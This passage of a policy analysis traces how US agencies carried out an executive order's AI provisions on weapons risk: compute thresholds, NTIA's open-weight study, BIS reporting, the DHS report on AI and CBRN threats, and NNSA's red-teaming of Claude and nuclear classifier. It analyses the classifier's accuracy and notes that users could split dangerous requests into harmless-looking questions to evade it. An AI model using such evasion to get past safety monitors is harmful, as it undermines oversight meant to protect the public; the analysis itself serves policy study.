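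Lowering the biological threshold would catch more of the specialised models, but also much harmless academic work. When Epoch AI first surveyed the field, over a dozen biology models were within a factor of ten of the 10^23 threshold, and training compute had been growing eight- to tenfold a year on average. At that rate, many more developers would soon have had to report. This is less likely in light of a later and larger survey, Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage*, which found that compute grew rapidly between 2017 and 2021 but much more slowly afterwards.

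The same number has a different effect under Europe's AI law. European guidelines use 10^23 operations as part of their test for a general-purpose model, but they also require that the model generate language, or turn text into images or video. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* explains that this appears to leave out biology models that meet the computing threshold.

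### NTIA's study of open-weight models

NTIA's task under section 4.6 was to advise the president on open-weight models, and it asked whether the danger described in the definition justified restrictions. It requested public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report in July.

NTIA took its public safety risks from the weapons and cyber clauses and gave evasion of control no section of its own. It did briefly mention that malicious use of open models could make highly capable systems harder for people to control. It also considered risks that the definition does not name, including sexual abuse imagery, political deepfakes and the use of American models by rival armies.

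NTIA's central idea was marginal risk, the extra risk that comes from publishing the weights. To count as marginal, a risk had to meet three conditions:

1. It is greater with open weights than with a comparable closed model.
2. It is greater with a dual-use foundation model than with other technology, such as a search engine or a smaller AI model.
3. It comes from future open models, over and above the risk from those already released.

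Suppose a new open model can explain why a laboratory experiment failed. If a closed chatbot explains it equally well to anyone who asks, the risk fails the first condition. It fails the second if a search engine works just as well, and the third if people have already downloaded an open model with the same ability. The third condition is there because nobody can take back published weights, so a restriction works best on models that developers have not yet released.

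This is a stricter test than uplift, which compares a model only with the other means available. It suits the narrow question NTIA had to answer, because a rule against open weights would do little good if closed models were equally dangerous. But the third condition can miss a risk that grows in small steps. If each new open model helped two more novices in 100 succeed than the one before (again an invented figure), ten releases would add 20 successes in 100, and no single release would look alarming. NTIA recognized part of this problem, warning that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another. It also proposed thresholds for each risk, which could catch a slow build-up if officials kept them fixed.

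NTIA also expected that proof of a serious danger might arrive only after a model's weights were public, because most research examines models that developers have already released. It suggested watching the best closed models for early warning, on the assumption that open models would reach similar abilities within months or years. It called that interval, in which officials could act, the "policymaking runway".

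NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence did not show that restrictions were justified, but also did not show that they never would be. A ban would also hamper outside safety research, might push developers abroad, and would achieve little if other countries allowed publication. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

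NTIA's report recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and act if the risks substantially outweighed the benefits. Action could go as far as forbidding a model's distribution. In the fact sheet it issued with the report, NTIA (2024) presented this advice as support for making powerful models' key components widely available. That was more favorable to openness than the report itself, which found the evidence insufficient either way.

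Monitoring was a defensible choice given the evidence available in 2024, but it depended on capacity that NTIA admitted the government lacked. Officials would need test results from closed models, which companies had little reason to publish. NTIA recommended mandatory audits and disclosures where appropriate. Six weeks later, BIS proposed collecting some of that information regularly.

### The proposed quarterly reports

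The rule that BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 would have replaced the one-off survey with permanent quarterly reporting. Companies would email BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After reporting, a company would have to keep filing for seven more quarters, even if it had nothing new to declare. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if the rule covered 15 companies.

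The draft regulation reproduces the definition from 3(k) in full, including the three dangers, but whether a company must report depends on compute alone, presumably because companies can calculate it in advance. The dangers are relevant only to the questions that follow. Even there, the regulation refers only to "relevant AI red-team testing", and the four interim test subjects appear in Commerce's explanation of the rule.

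Some of the details differ from the order:

- **Clusters:** BIS dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by spreading them over several connected sites. It also raised the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some slower clusters that the order covered.
- **Biology models:** BIS left these to a separate survey. Under the rule as drafted, ESMC 6B would not have triggered a report.
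- **Who reports:** The rule covered US citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and anyone located in the United States. Universities and other non-commercial groups counted as companies.
- **Subjects:** Besides the order's three, BIS added "other information" on safety, reliability and national security risks. In the Federal Register notice, Commerce attributed this fourth subject to section 4.2(a)(i), where the order's text has only three.

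The extra subject was broad enough to let BIS ask about chemical weapons, nuclear weapons or deception, all of which the interim list had left out.

BIS told the public that the reports would be vital for ensuring that models met stringent standards of safety and reliability, could withstand cyber attacks and carried limited risk of misuse. BIS overstated what the rule could do, because the rule set no safety standard, and a company with an alarming test result would have met its obligations just by reporting it.

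BIS asked for comments on the timetable, the thresholds and how to store such sensitive information. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, recommended that the quarterly reports give a fuller picture of red-teaming and safety practices. It also proposed a registry of chips and a confidential channel through which employees could pass on information vital to national defence. Without such a channel, BIS had to rely on each company's account of its own tests. The channel would have addressed that weakness, though not where a company had run no tests.

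The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. The entry of the same title in AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November, and Commerce had not finalized it when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 the following January. The draft cited three sources of authority: the Defense Production Act, an older order delegating the president's powers under it, and Executive Order 14110. The revocation removed only the last of these, so Commerce could still have sent AI developers compulsory surveys under the Act, but was no longer required to by an order.

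## The Homeland Security report on AI and CBRN threats

Commerce could ask companies what they had found in their own tests, but section 4.4(a)(i) also called for the government to do its own analysis. It gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats. DHS had to report to the president on which types of AI model might pose such risks to the United States. It also had to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the training, deployment, publication and use of those models, including requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails.

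This task was broader than the definition in 3(k). It covered any type of AI model, so the department could consider small, specialised biology models that were not dual-use foundation models. It also wasn't limited to help for non-experts. The phrase "regulating or overseeing" meant the department could answer without proposing regulation.

### An office under threat of closure

DHS gave the job to its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD), which trained and equipped police, border officers and other agencies to detect CBRN weapons before an attack. Assistant Secretary Mary Ellen Callahan, a lawyer who had handled privacy and cybersecurity at Disney, led the office.

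Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023) reported that the office's legal authorization would expire on 21 December 2023, less than two months after Biden signed the order, and that hundreds of employees could lose their jobs. Congress granted an extension. Callahan told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that her staff had worked on the report under this threat, and that it demonstrated the office's value. An office in that position has a motive to exaggerate the danger, but Callahan said the work had left her less worried than before, which makes her account somewhat more credible.

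Her staff spoke to all the major developers of large language models, as well as foreign allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics, and then took their findings to other agencies. On 29 April 2024, DHS (2024) announced that it had submitted the report to the president, but it published only a fact sheet. The president's advisers recommended releasing the full report. MeriTalk reports that the full 24 pages came out on Friday 21 June, and other coverage from that week supports this date, although Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) gives the following Monday.

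### The office's account of the threat

CWMD expected AI to lower the barriers to chemical and biological weapons for many kinds of people. In a passage that Bloomberg Government quotes, it wrote that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks" by making malign actors better at conceiving and carrying out attacks. Some coverage was less cautious. Barr (2024) wrote in the ABC article *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* that AI "will" make such attacks easier.

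Callahan told the Washington AI Network that AI had not yet made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat, and that she wanted standards in place before it did. In a May 2024 interview with FedScoop (*DHS official*), she compared ChatGPT, as others had, to an undergraduate biology student on the user's shoulder who might later become a graduate student. She thought the danger of someone using such help to make something physical was perhaps three to five years away, and hoped that doing so would still be hard then.

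Callahan said her office reached these conclusions through consultations, and she did not mention any experiment that measured uplift. Her statement that AI had not yet made weapons easier to create is therefore best read as informed expert judgement. The office also had technical reasons for caution about current models. Axios' *DHS* reports that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates, invented answers and relied on questionable data. CWMD expected further development to improve their accuracy, although experts told Axios that some of these errors might be hard to remove.

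The report covers people other than the non-experts in 3(k). The office worried about states and non-state groups obtaining the weights of sensitive models. It also considered scientists who create something dangerous by accident, which the weapons clause does not address.

According to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), CWMD warned that "known limitations" in US biological and chemical security rules, and in their enforcement, could make dangerous research more likely as scientists used more AI tools. One gap opened in July 2023, when Congress let the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards expire. Under this DHS programme, high-risk chemical sites had to protect their stocks from terrorists. Callahan said it would be great to have those standards in force.

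Another concern was the "cloud laboratory", where machines carry out experiments using instructions that customers send over the internet. An attacker could use one without owning equipment or having much practical skill. According to Defense One, the office warned that someone could use such laboratories to develop parts of a weapon unnoticed. An operator might see only one harmless-looking step of a longer plan.

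For everyone else, making the weapon remained the main obstacle. Callahan told Nover, in *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, that physically creating these threats was still hard and that many steps separated an idea from its execution. Javed Ali, a former counterterrorism official at the National Security Council, similarly told ABC that he expected AI to help more with research and theoretical design than with manufacture and use, especially for nuclear weapons. If they are right, cloud laboratories deserve particular attention because they could make weapons easier to produce.

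### Why the report concentrates on chemical and biological weapons

The White House had asked about all four kinds of CBRN threat, but the office wrote mainly about chemical and biological ones. Callahan told Nover this was because AI was further along in chemistry and biology, and some models already contained formulas from both fields. Developers had trained their models on the public web, where such information is easy to find, while much nuclear and radiological research sits on closed or classified networks. The Energy Department was also preparing a separate classified report on nuclear threats. Callahan stressed that her office's choice reflected how soon AI might matter in each field, not a judgment that a biological attack would be worse than a nuclear one.

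This division of work was sensible, but both departments may have given radiological weapons little attention. Callahan said she had left both nuclear and radiological questions to the Energy Department, whose spokesperson mentioned only nuclear threats. Radiological weapons pose a different problem from nuclear ones because an attacker needs radioactive material but not a nuclear bomb design.

### "Pathway defeat"

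Callahan summed up the office's approach as "pathway defeat". An attacker has to complete several steps, such as choosing an agent, learning how to make it, obtaining materials, producing it and releasing it. The government and companies can stop the attack at any of these steps. Callahan wanted "off-ramps" throughout, including some early enough to keep the attacker from obtaining a new formula.

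A calculation with invented numbers shows the appeal of this approach. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of success at each, regardless of the others. The chance of completing all five is 0.6^5, or about 8 per cent. A safeguard that halves the attacker's chance at any one step also halves the overall chance, to about 4 per cent. Officials can therefore choose the step where a safeguard is cheapest or does least harm to legitimate research.

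The same arithmetic supports Callahan's point about physical production. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of producing the agent, the overall chance of success cannot exceed 1 per cent, however much a model helps with the design.

But small improvements also multiply across steps. If a model raised the attacker's chance at every step from 60 to 70 per cent, the overall chance would more than double, to about 17 per cent. A tester who looked at one step at a time might find none of these improvements alarming. The steps in a real attack also depend on each other, since an attacker who is skilled or has a good assistant is likely to do better at all of them.

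### What the office recommended

CWMD's most direct proposal for the design stage was to create criteria for keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases that developers could use to train AI, or for protecting it in other ways. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* gives the office's example of such data, genetic sequences associated with disease or toxicity. A model trained without this data should be worse at suggesting how to make an agent more harmful.

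Removing the model's refusals would not restore this knowledge. Callahan told Nover that she was more concerned about what models contain than whether they were open-source. But someone with a copy of the data could still train an open model on it. Callahan conceded that information already on the internet would be very hard to protect, so the proposal would work best for unpublished data. It could also hinder vaccine researchers, who study the same sequences to learn how a pathogen causes disease.

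For specialised models, CWMD proposed "granular release practices" covering source code and weights. The phrase suggests partial release, such as giving weights to known laboratories and a restricted online version to the public. This would make it harder for an attacker to get a powerful design tool and retrain it privately. Defense One reports that CWMD wanted federal guidance on such practices for biological design tools and for foundation models specific to biology or chemistry. CWMD also recommended protecting sensitive weights from theft and leaks, including by insiders, since limiting release achieves little if someone can steal the complete model.

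That July, NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being. This did not contradict CWMD's position, since CWMD wanted the government to support release practices for sensitive tools, not to impose a ban. Still, a developer looking for federal advice that summer would have found CWMD encouraging graded release and NTIA promoting openness.

The office proposed federal standards for evaluating chatbots, made up of questions or lines of questioning, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". The standards would target the steps where an attacker needs advice, such as choosing a method or working out why an experiment failed. Lines of questioning matter because a user can split a dangerous request into several harmless-looking ones. Even a well-chosen threshold would not measure uplift, which is how much a chatbot's help adds to what an attacker could already do.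 FedScoop found it unclear what the recommendation would involve in practice.

Callahan wanted companies to run these tests themselves. She said they all wanted to do the right thing but went about it differently. Some had hired chemists and biologists, some relied on their usual security staff, and others asked the government to examine their work. Her office recommended giving companies benchmarks and guidelines, and did not want the government to red-team private models.

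CWMD also suggested training the evaluators and red teams who run such tests on particular high-risk materials and ways of spreading them, provided the trainees passed background checks or obtained security clearances. This training would help testers notice when a model gave useful help with production or release, which a general security tester could easily miss, but it would not block any step by itself. The vetting is necessary because the training would pass on dangerous knowledge.

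Customer checks would apply to people seeking specialised tools, data or services. The office called this "Know Your Customer", a banking term for verifying who a client is. It wanted stricter access to biological design tools and to chemical retrosynthesis tools, which work backwards from a desired molecule to the ingredients and reactions needed to make it. Callahan suggested similar checks for subscription databases, which AI developers could not simply collect from the public web. These checks would not stop someone who uses a free tool or a scientist who already has legitimate access.

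At the production stage, the office proposed more oversight of access to remote-controlled laboratories and suggested that biological laboratories might appoint an official to guard the "digital-to-physical frontier", the point where a digital design becomes a real substance. The order separately addressed another check at this point, screening purchases of synthetic DNA. If production is the main obstacle, the office's proposals for this stage may be its most useful, since they could stop an attacker whichever model produced the design.

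"Safe harbour" reporting would also help mainly at the later steps. Callahan told Nover that laboratory staff and sellers would report anything that seemed wrong, and that people who reported a problem could receive protection from civil or criminal action. Such reports could expose an attacker who orders unusual materials or works in a shared laboratory. The legal protection would also encourage a researcher who had accidentally created a new threat to come forward, when they might otherwise stay silent for fear of prosecution. Callahan acknowledged that this protection might require regulation.

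The office also recommended defensive uses of AI, as the order had invited it to. According to CDO Magazine, these included designing and testing protective equipment, vaccines and synthetic antibodies. Axios also lists tools for tracing an attack to its source and for monitoring compliance with weapons treaties.

### How well the report met its mandate

Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024) reports that CWMD identified distinct types of AI model that might enable or worsen chemical or biological threats. These included biological design tools and other specialised models, for which CWMD proposed different safeguards than for chatbots.

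The recommendations also cover all four stages the White House had named, but at each stage the office left important decisions to others.

| Stage | Main recommendation | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Keep sensitive data out of public databases | Which data to exclude or protect |
| Deployment | Outside testing before release; thresholds for dangerous answers | Which questions to ask and where to set the thresholds |
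| Publication | Graded release of code and weights | Who should receive what |
| Use | Customer checks for high-risk tools | How strict the checks should be |

Some of this vagueness was unavoidable, because a public list of the most dangerous questions or sequences would help an attacker. Callahan wanted experts to turn sensitive knowledge into unclassified tools that companies could use without receiving instructions for making a weapon. But secrecy doesn't explain why the office left so much for agencies to agree on later. FedScoop reports that many of the office's proposals concerned building consensus, adding AI to existing biodefence plans and agreeing on what to classify.

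The report fell furthest short of the White House's request on requirements for safety evaluations. The White House had asked for recommendations that included such requirements. The office proposed a standard framework for outside testing before release and hazard reporting afterwards, but based it on the companies' voluntary commitments. Defense One notes that none of the findings were enforceable.

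Callahan told Nover that her office was not seeking new powers or regulations "in the first instance". She and Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas thought regulation tended to be reactive and might not keep pace with the technology. She preferred to start with standards for developers, then use existing law on export controls, foreign investment, intellectual property and technology transfer. If gaps remained, the government could go to Congress. She also suggested that companies might face civil penalties for breaking their voluntary commitments.

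Starting with standards was reasonable in 2024, because a law requiring safety tests is of little use if nobody knows what a good test looks like. Existing law was a weaker answer. Export controls can stop a sale to a hostile state, but copyright claims are unlikely to deter someone prepared to build a biological weapon, though they might help a scientific publisher stop an AI company from training on its database. According to FedScoop, the office listed the absence of an "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for AI research among the main challenges. It had also warned about weaknesses in the biological and chemical rules, and a report to the president was an obvious place to suggest how Congress might fix them.

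Callahan's example also supports regulation. She told the Washington AI Network about online advertising in the early 2000s, when companies made voluntary commitments to avoid legislation. Each company interpreted its promises differently, which led to a "race to the bottom". She concluded that AI developers needed clear, shared standards. But she also said that the advertising scheme had no real enforcement mechanism, and her office's recommendations would not have created one for AI developers either.

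### What happened to the recommendations and the office

After the report's release, a DHS spokesperson said CWMD would explore how to carry out the recommendations through existing groups led by the White House, and would add AI to its regular threat assessments. In July 2024, Callahan said her office was working on an implementation plan. She expected most of the guidance to reach companies through the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute (AISI), which had taken part in the discussions and had just hired staff to work on CBRN threats.

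The report's particular safeguards are hard to trace into practice. NIST, the institute's parent body, published its draft guidance on misuse that summer, and the draft partly overlapped with the report. But the White House had already asked NIST for testing guidelines in section 4.1(a) of the order, so the draft is poor evidence that anyone adopted Homeland Security's ideas. The office's defensive work is easier to document. It already used AI in some detection systems, and Georgia Tech's *Counter WMD Official Shares How She Prepares for America's Worst Day* describes its research that autumn into using AI to identify biological hazards faster.

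Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 did not repeal any of the recommendations, because none had legal force. Soon afterward, however, Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* reported that Trump's cost-cutting team was close to shutting the recommendations' main sponsor, CWMD, which had about 250 federal employees and roughly twice as many contractors. Callahan, who had left government, objected in The Hill's *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. She cited the AI study among the office's work and wrote that AI could "eventually" lower the barriers to weapons.

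The House had voted to renew the office in 2023, but Senator Rand Paul held up the renewal, and the office continued under temporary extensions in funding laws. Funding for the whole department then lapsed in mid-February 2026. According to *Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Shutdown Impacts* (2026), CWMD had no legal authority to exist during such a lapse.

The lapse ended on 30 April, when the House passed the department's funding bill for the year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, a statement explaining an earlier version of the bill, shows how Congress planned to divide the office's work. The emergency management agency, FEMA, would take over training and support for local biological defence, and border officials would run the radiation detectors at ports. The policy office at headquarters would assess CBRN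 risks, the function closest to the AI study. The statement also directed the department to appoint a coordinator for CBRN and explosive threats and to explain how it would avoid any "degradation" of the office's former functions. The statement's table of transferred functions does not list AI misuse separately.

*DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026), a blog post on chemical security, reported in May that the office no longer existed. Coyle thought some of the transfers made sense, such as giving the radiation detectors to the border agency. But he expected the department to give weapons of mass destruction less attention now that a civil service coordinator had replaced an assistant secretary. The law that created the office still called for an assistant secretary to lead it, and Coyle urged Congress to rewrite the law.

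## The Energy Department's nuclear assessments and the division of testing

Homeland Security's weapons office left nuclear and radiological threats to the Energy Department, which had its own assignment in section 4.1(b) of the order. The department maintains the American nuclear stockpile through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), so some of its staff can tell whether a chatbot's answer about a nuclear bomb is correct. AI companies probably employ few such people, and secrecy law limits what those employees could tell their colleagues.

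### What section 4.1(b) required

Biden gave the department until 26 July 2024 to plan tools and "testbeds" (facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests) for evaluating AI models. The tools had to work on systems somewhat more capable than those of the day and, at a minimum, evaluate whether a model could generate outputs that "may represent" nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats or hazards. The department also had to develop guardrails against these risks. It could do this work only to guard against the threats. That restriction was sensible, because a thorough test of whether a model can design a weapon might produce part of a design.

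The order does not define a "nonproliferation" threat. The word normally refers to efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, so the threat would presumably include advice on hiding an enrichment plant from inspectors or getting around export controls.

| | Definition in 3(k) | Energy's task in 4.1(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Nuclear, biological, chemical; radiological not named |
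| Cyber attack | Powerful automated attacks on many kinds of target | Only as a threat to infrastructure or energy |
| Evasion of human control | Named | Not named |
| Who causes the harm | Non-experts, for weapons | Nobody specified |
| What to examine | Performance at seriously dangerous tasks | Outputs that may represent a threat or hazard |

The difference in the last row matters most in practice. The weapons clause in 3(k) calls for measuring uplift. Under 4.1(b), a tester could read a model's answer, recognise something sensitive and record a threat without asking whether the user could have found it in a library. This is a crude measure of danger, but it suits nuclear secrets because officials worry about the information getting out, whoever receives it. The word "hazards" also seems to cover accidents, such as those caused by bad advice to someone running a power station.

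Some senators wanted to put the task into law, but Congress never passed their bill. The U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy AI Act*, from July 2024, cited section 4.1(b) and would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years for a wider AI programme at the department. Its definition of a "foundation model" repeated the five conditions of 3(k) almost word for word but dropped the three examples of danger. Instead, the bill would have required the department to classify at least seven kinds of risk. Several came from 4.1(b), with radiological threats added. Another was a model's ability to generate information at a given level of classification, and two concerned models that deceive their operators or act on their own against human intentions. These two would have made the department responsible for a version of the order's third danger, which the order had assigned to no agency.

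### The classified report

Callahan told Nover about Energy's separate classified report but didn't name its legal basis. Section 4.1(b) called for a plan and tools, not an assessment of the threat, so the report may have been Energy's contribution to the CBRN evaluation in section 4.4, or the White House may have asked for it separately.

There appears to be no public confirmation that the Energy Department finished its assessment. This is weak evidence that the work stopped, since agencies don't routinely announce classified documents. But it means outsiders can't tell which models the department examined, whether it tested them or relied on expert judgement, or whether any of them produced something not already in the open literature. Nor can they criticise the department's reasoning on its half of the CBRN question, as they could with Homeland Security's published report.

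### Testing Claude in a top secret environment

In November 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that NNSA had begun red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that April and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pilot was due to run until February 2025. Amazon's cloud business helped prepare the model for government use, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

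The testers looked for ways that people might abuse the model, including to develop weapons. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that her agency wanted to test AI's ability to "generate outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". Her wording is close to that of section 4.1(b) but adds radiological risks. The similarity suggests that her agency saw the tests as part of carrying out the order, though neither she nor the company is quoted as saying so.

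Anthropic did not disclose what NNSA found because the subject is sensitive. It planned to share findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. The public knows that the tests took place and which models NNSA examined, but not whether Claude gave anyone useful help.

### The nuclear classifier

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic started building a safeguard: a classifier, which is a separate AI system that sorts conversations into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported on the classifier on 21 August, when Anthropic was already running it on a limited amount of Claude traffic.

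Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company and NNSA developed a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used NNSA's examples to generate hundreds of artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

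NNSA could not hand over its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they used artificial prompts instead. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300.

Anthropic reported that, in this test, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. The last figure is the "96% accuracy" in the announcement.

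These numbers also reveal roughly what the test contained. Since the classifier raised no false alarms, all its mistakes were worrying prompts that it missed. If *p* is the share of worrying prompts in the test, then:

- share of all prompts missed = 5.2% × *p* = 3.8%
- *p* = 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or about 73%

In a test of 300 prompts, that means about 219 worrying ones and 81 harmless ones, with 11 misses. A classifier that labelled every prompt as worrying would have scored 73 per cent.

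Real traffic is very different from the test prompts. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations rare, and most of them come from students, engineers and people following the news. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 in a million conversations are worrying. A classifier that caught 95 of them but also flagged one in every thousand harmless conversations would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in ten of its flags would be genuine. The test could not have ruled out that error rate, because a classifier with it would still have had about a 92 per cent chance of flagging none of the 81 harmless prompts.

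Anthropic took the absence of false alarms as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussion. But once in use, it flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, where nuclear weapons were in the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, showed that they were harmless. This is a reasonable remedy, and the company deserves some credit for reporting the errors. It gave no accuracy figure for real conversations, and a detection rate would be hard to calculate because it would require finding the worrying conversations that the classifier missed.

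The best evidence that the classifier works outside the test came by accident, when some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, unaware that it was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts and the classifier flagged them. This shows that it can recognise an open attempt, but Anthropic published no results for the harder case of someone who spreads a project over many innocent-sounding questions.

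The test also may not have been fully independent. Axios writes that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train and to test the classifier. The score would be too high if the same prompts served both purposes, or if the final figures came from prompts that had already guided the changes. It isn't clear from Anthropic's account whether either happened.

The 96 per cent figure measures how well the classifier sorts conversations by subject. The classifier could score this high whether Claude would help a bomb-maker a great deal or not at all. The secret red-teaming addressed how much help Claude would give.

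### Would a bomb programme need a chatbot?

A sceptic might say that this effort protects against the wrong people. A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes a large industrial plant. Governments that can build such a plant can also employ physicists, and they are unlikely to send their questions to an American company that can read them. The general physics has been public for decades. An amateur who consults Claude still has no material for a bomb.

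This is largely right as an argument against the classifier, which is very unlikely to stop a state. A government that wanted an AI assistant could download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, where Anthropic could not monitor it.

The case for testing the models is stronger. A state programme can have money but lack particular skills, such as machining unusual metals or modelling an explosion, and an AI model might speed up the work even if it isn't necessary. Only people with access to weapons data can properly test whether current models can do this. The objection also applies less to radiological weapons, because hospitals and industry already use suitable radioactive sources.

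There is also a legal reason for testing. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is "restricted data" unless the government has released it, regardless of who produced it. A model that pieced together a real design detail from public documents could therefore create a secrecy problem even if the user posed no threat. This concern fits the wording of 4.1(b) much better than that of 3(k), which is about help to people who might build a weapon.

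### The memorandum of October 2024

The order gave testing tasks to several agencies without settling who would test what. A year later, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) divided the work by type of threat. It assigned a large part to the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which became the government's main contact with AI developers.

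| Threat | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | AISI | The AI Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AISI | None yet; Energy, Homeland Security and AISI to write a roadmap |
| Nuclear and radiological | NNSA | NNSA |
| Models acting autonomously | AISI | Nobody assigned |

All pre-release testing of private companies' models, classified or unclassified, was voluntary. AISI had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The agencies did not need companies' cooperation to test open-weight models, which anyone could download.

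Biden gave NNSA more detailed instructions than the order had. Within 120 days, NNSA had to seek the ability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks, using restricted data where necessary. It would need automated tests, a way for human red-teamers to query a model, and a secure way to move companies' models into its facilities. Within 180 days, the Energy Department had to use this system for a first evaluation and finish within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model. The timetable was demanding for work with classified material, but a slower test would be of little use to a company about to release a product.

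NNSA had to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that could improve their performance. Testing modified models would have applied the "easily modified" part of section 3(k) to one kind of weapon.

The NSA had to find out how much AI misuse could speed up offensive cyber operations. This comes close to measuring uplift, since it means comparing an operation's speed with and without the model. Classified testing for chemical and biological weapons had barely begun. The three agencies had 210 days to agree on how to do it, and Energy had 270 days to set up a pilot project with suitable facilities. Among other things, they had to consider how to keep others from mistaking the tests for weapons development. A foreign intelligence service might reasonably misread a government laboratory's request that a model improve a pathogen, even if the laboratory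 only wanted to see whether the model could.

This division gave each test to people with the necessary knowledge and clearances, but it also made the results harder to share with developers. Agencies had to send their results to AISI within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, and AISI would then tell the developer about any serious danger and recommend what to do. A developer can do little with a warning if the reason for it is secret. NNSA's list of indicators for Anthropic is one practical answer, because it left out the underlying weapons data but still gave the company something to build with.

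At least once a year, the department also had to send the president an assessment that summarised its evaluations, recommended any corrective action and judged whether its methods were good enough. The first was due by 21 July 2025. There seems to be no public information on whether the White House received it.

In October 2024, the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) presented the memorandum as confirming the department's lead on nuclear and radiological testing. The department said it would also coordinate assessments of chemical, biological and other threats across the government. This was a more prominent role than Biden's memorandum gave it, since AISI led the unclassified tests and shared the planning of the classified ones.

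### After the revocation

Every testing task with a deadline fell due after Trump took office, the earliest on 21 February 2025. He revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but the memorandum was a separate document and did not lapse with it, though Trump issued his own memorandum, NSPM-11, in June 2026. AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

Axios had written that it was unclear whether the government's testing partnerships would survive the change of president. NNSA's work with Anthropic continued at first, and the two announced their classifier seven months into Trump's term. A dispute over military use of AI posed a larger threat. PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 the administration told all agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused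 to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Trump gave agencies six months to phase the technology out. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology.

Neither side appears to have announced how the review ended. Testing Claude for dangerous knowledge is different from using it for government work, so an exception would have made sense. Anthropic could keep running the classifier by itself, but without NNSA it would lack the secret knowledge needed to update the indicators.

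In March 2026, the Department of Energy's web page *AI* still said that NNSA leads the testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk on the government's behalf, in nearly the same words as the October 2024 announcement. A newer department page, which replaces "AI" with "SI" (for "Super Intelligence") almost throughout, lists adversarial testing against CBRN threats and cyber threats to the power grid, and also mentions testbeds. These topics largely match those in section 4.1(b), with radiological threats added and nonproliferation left out. The newer page attributes the work only to unnamed executive orders and memoranda, and web pages often outlast the programmes they describe, so these statements are modest evidence of what NNSA tests.

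Money is better evidence. In December 2025, NNSA began a project worth $28,372,000 with support from a federal fund for upgrading agencies' computer systems. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes three parts:

- automatic mapping of wildfires, which can threaten nuclear sites
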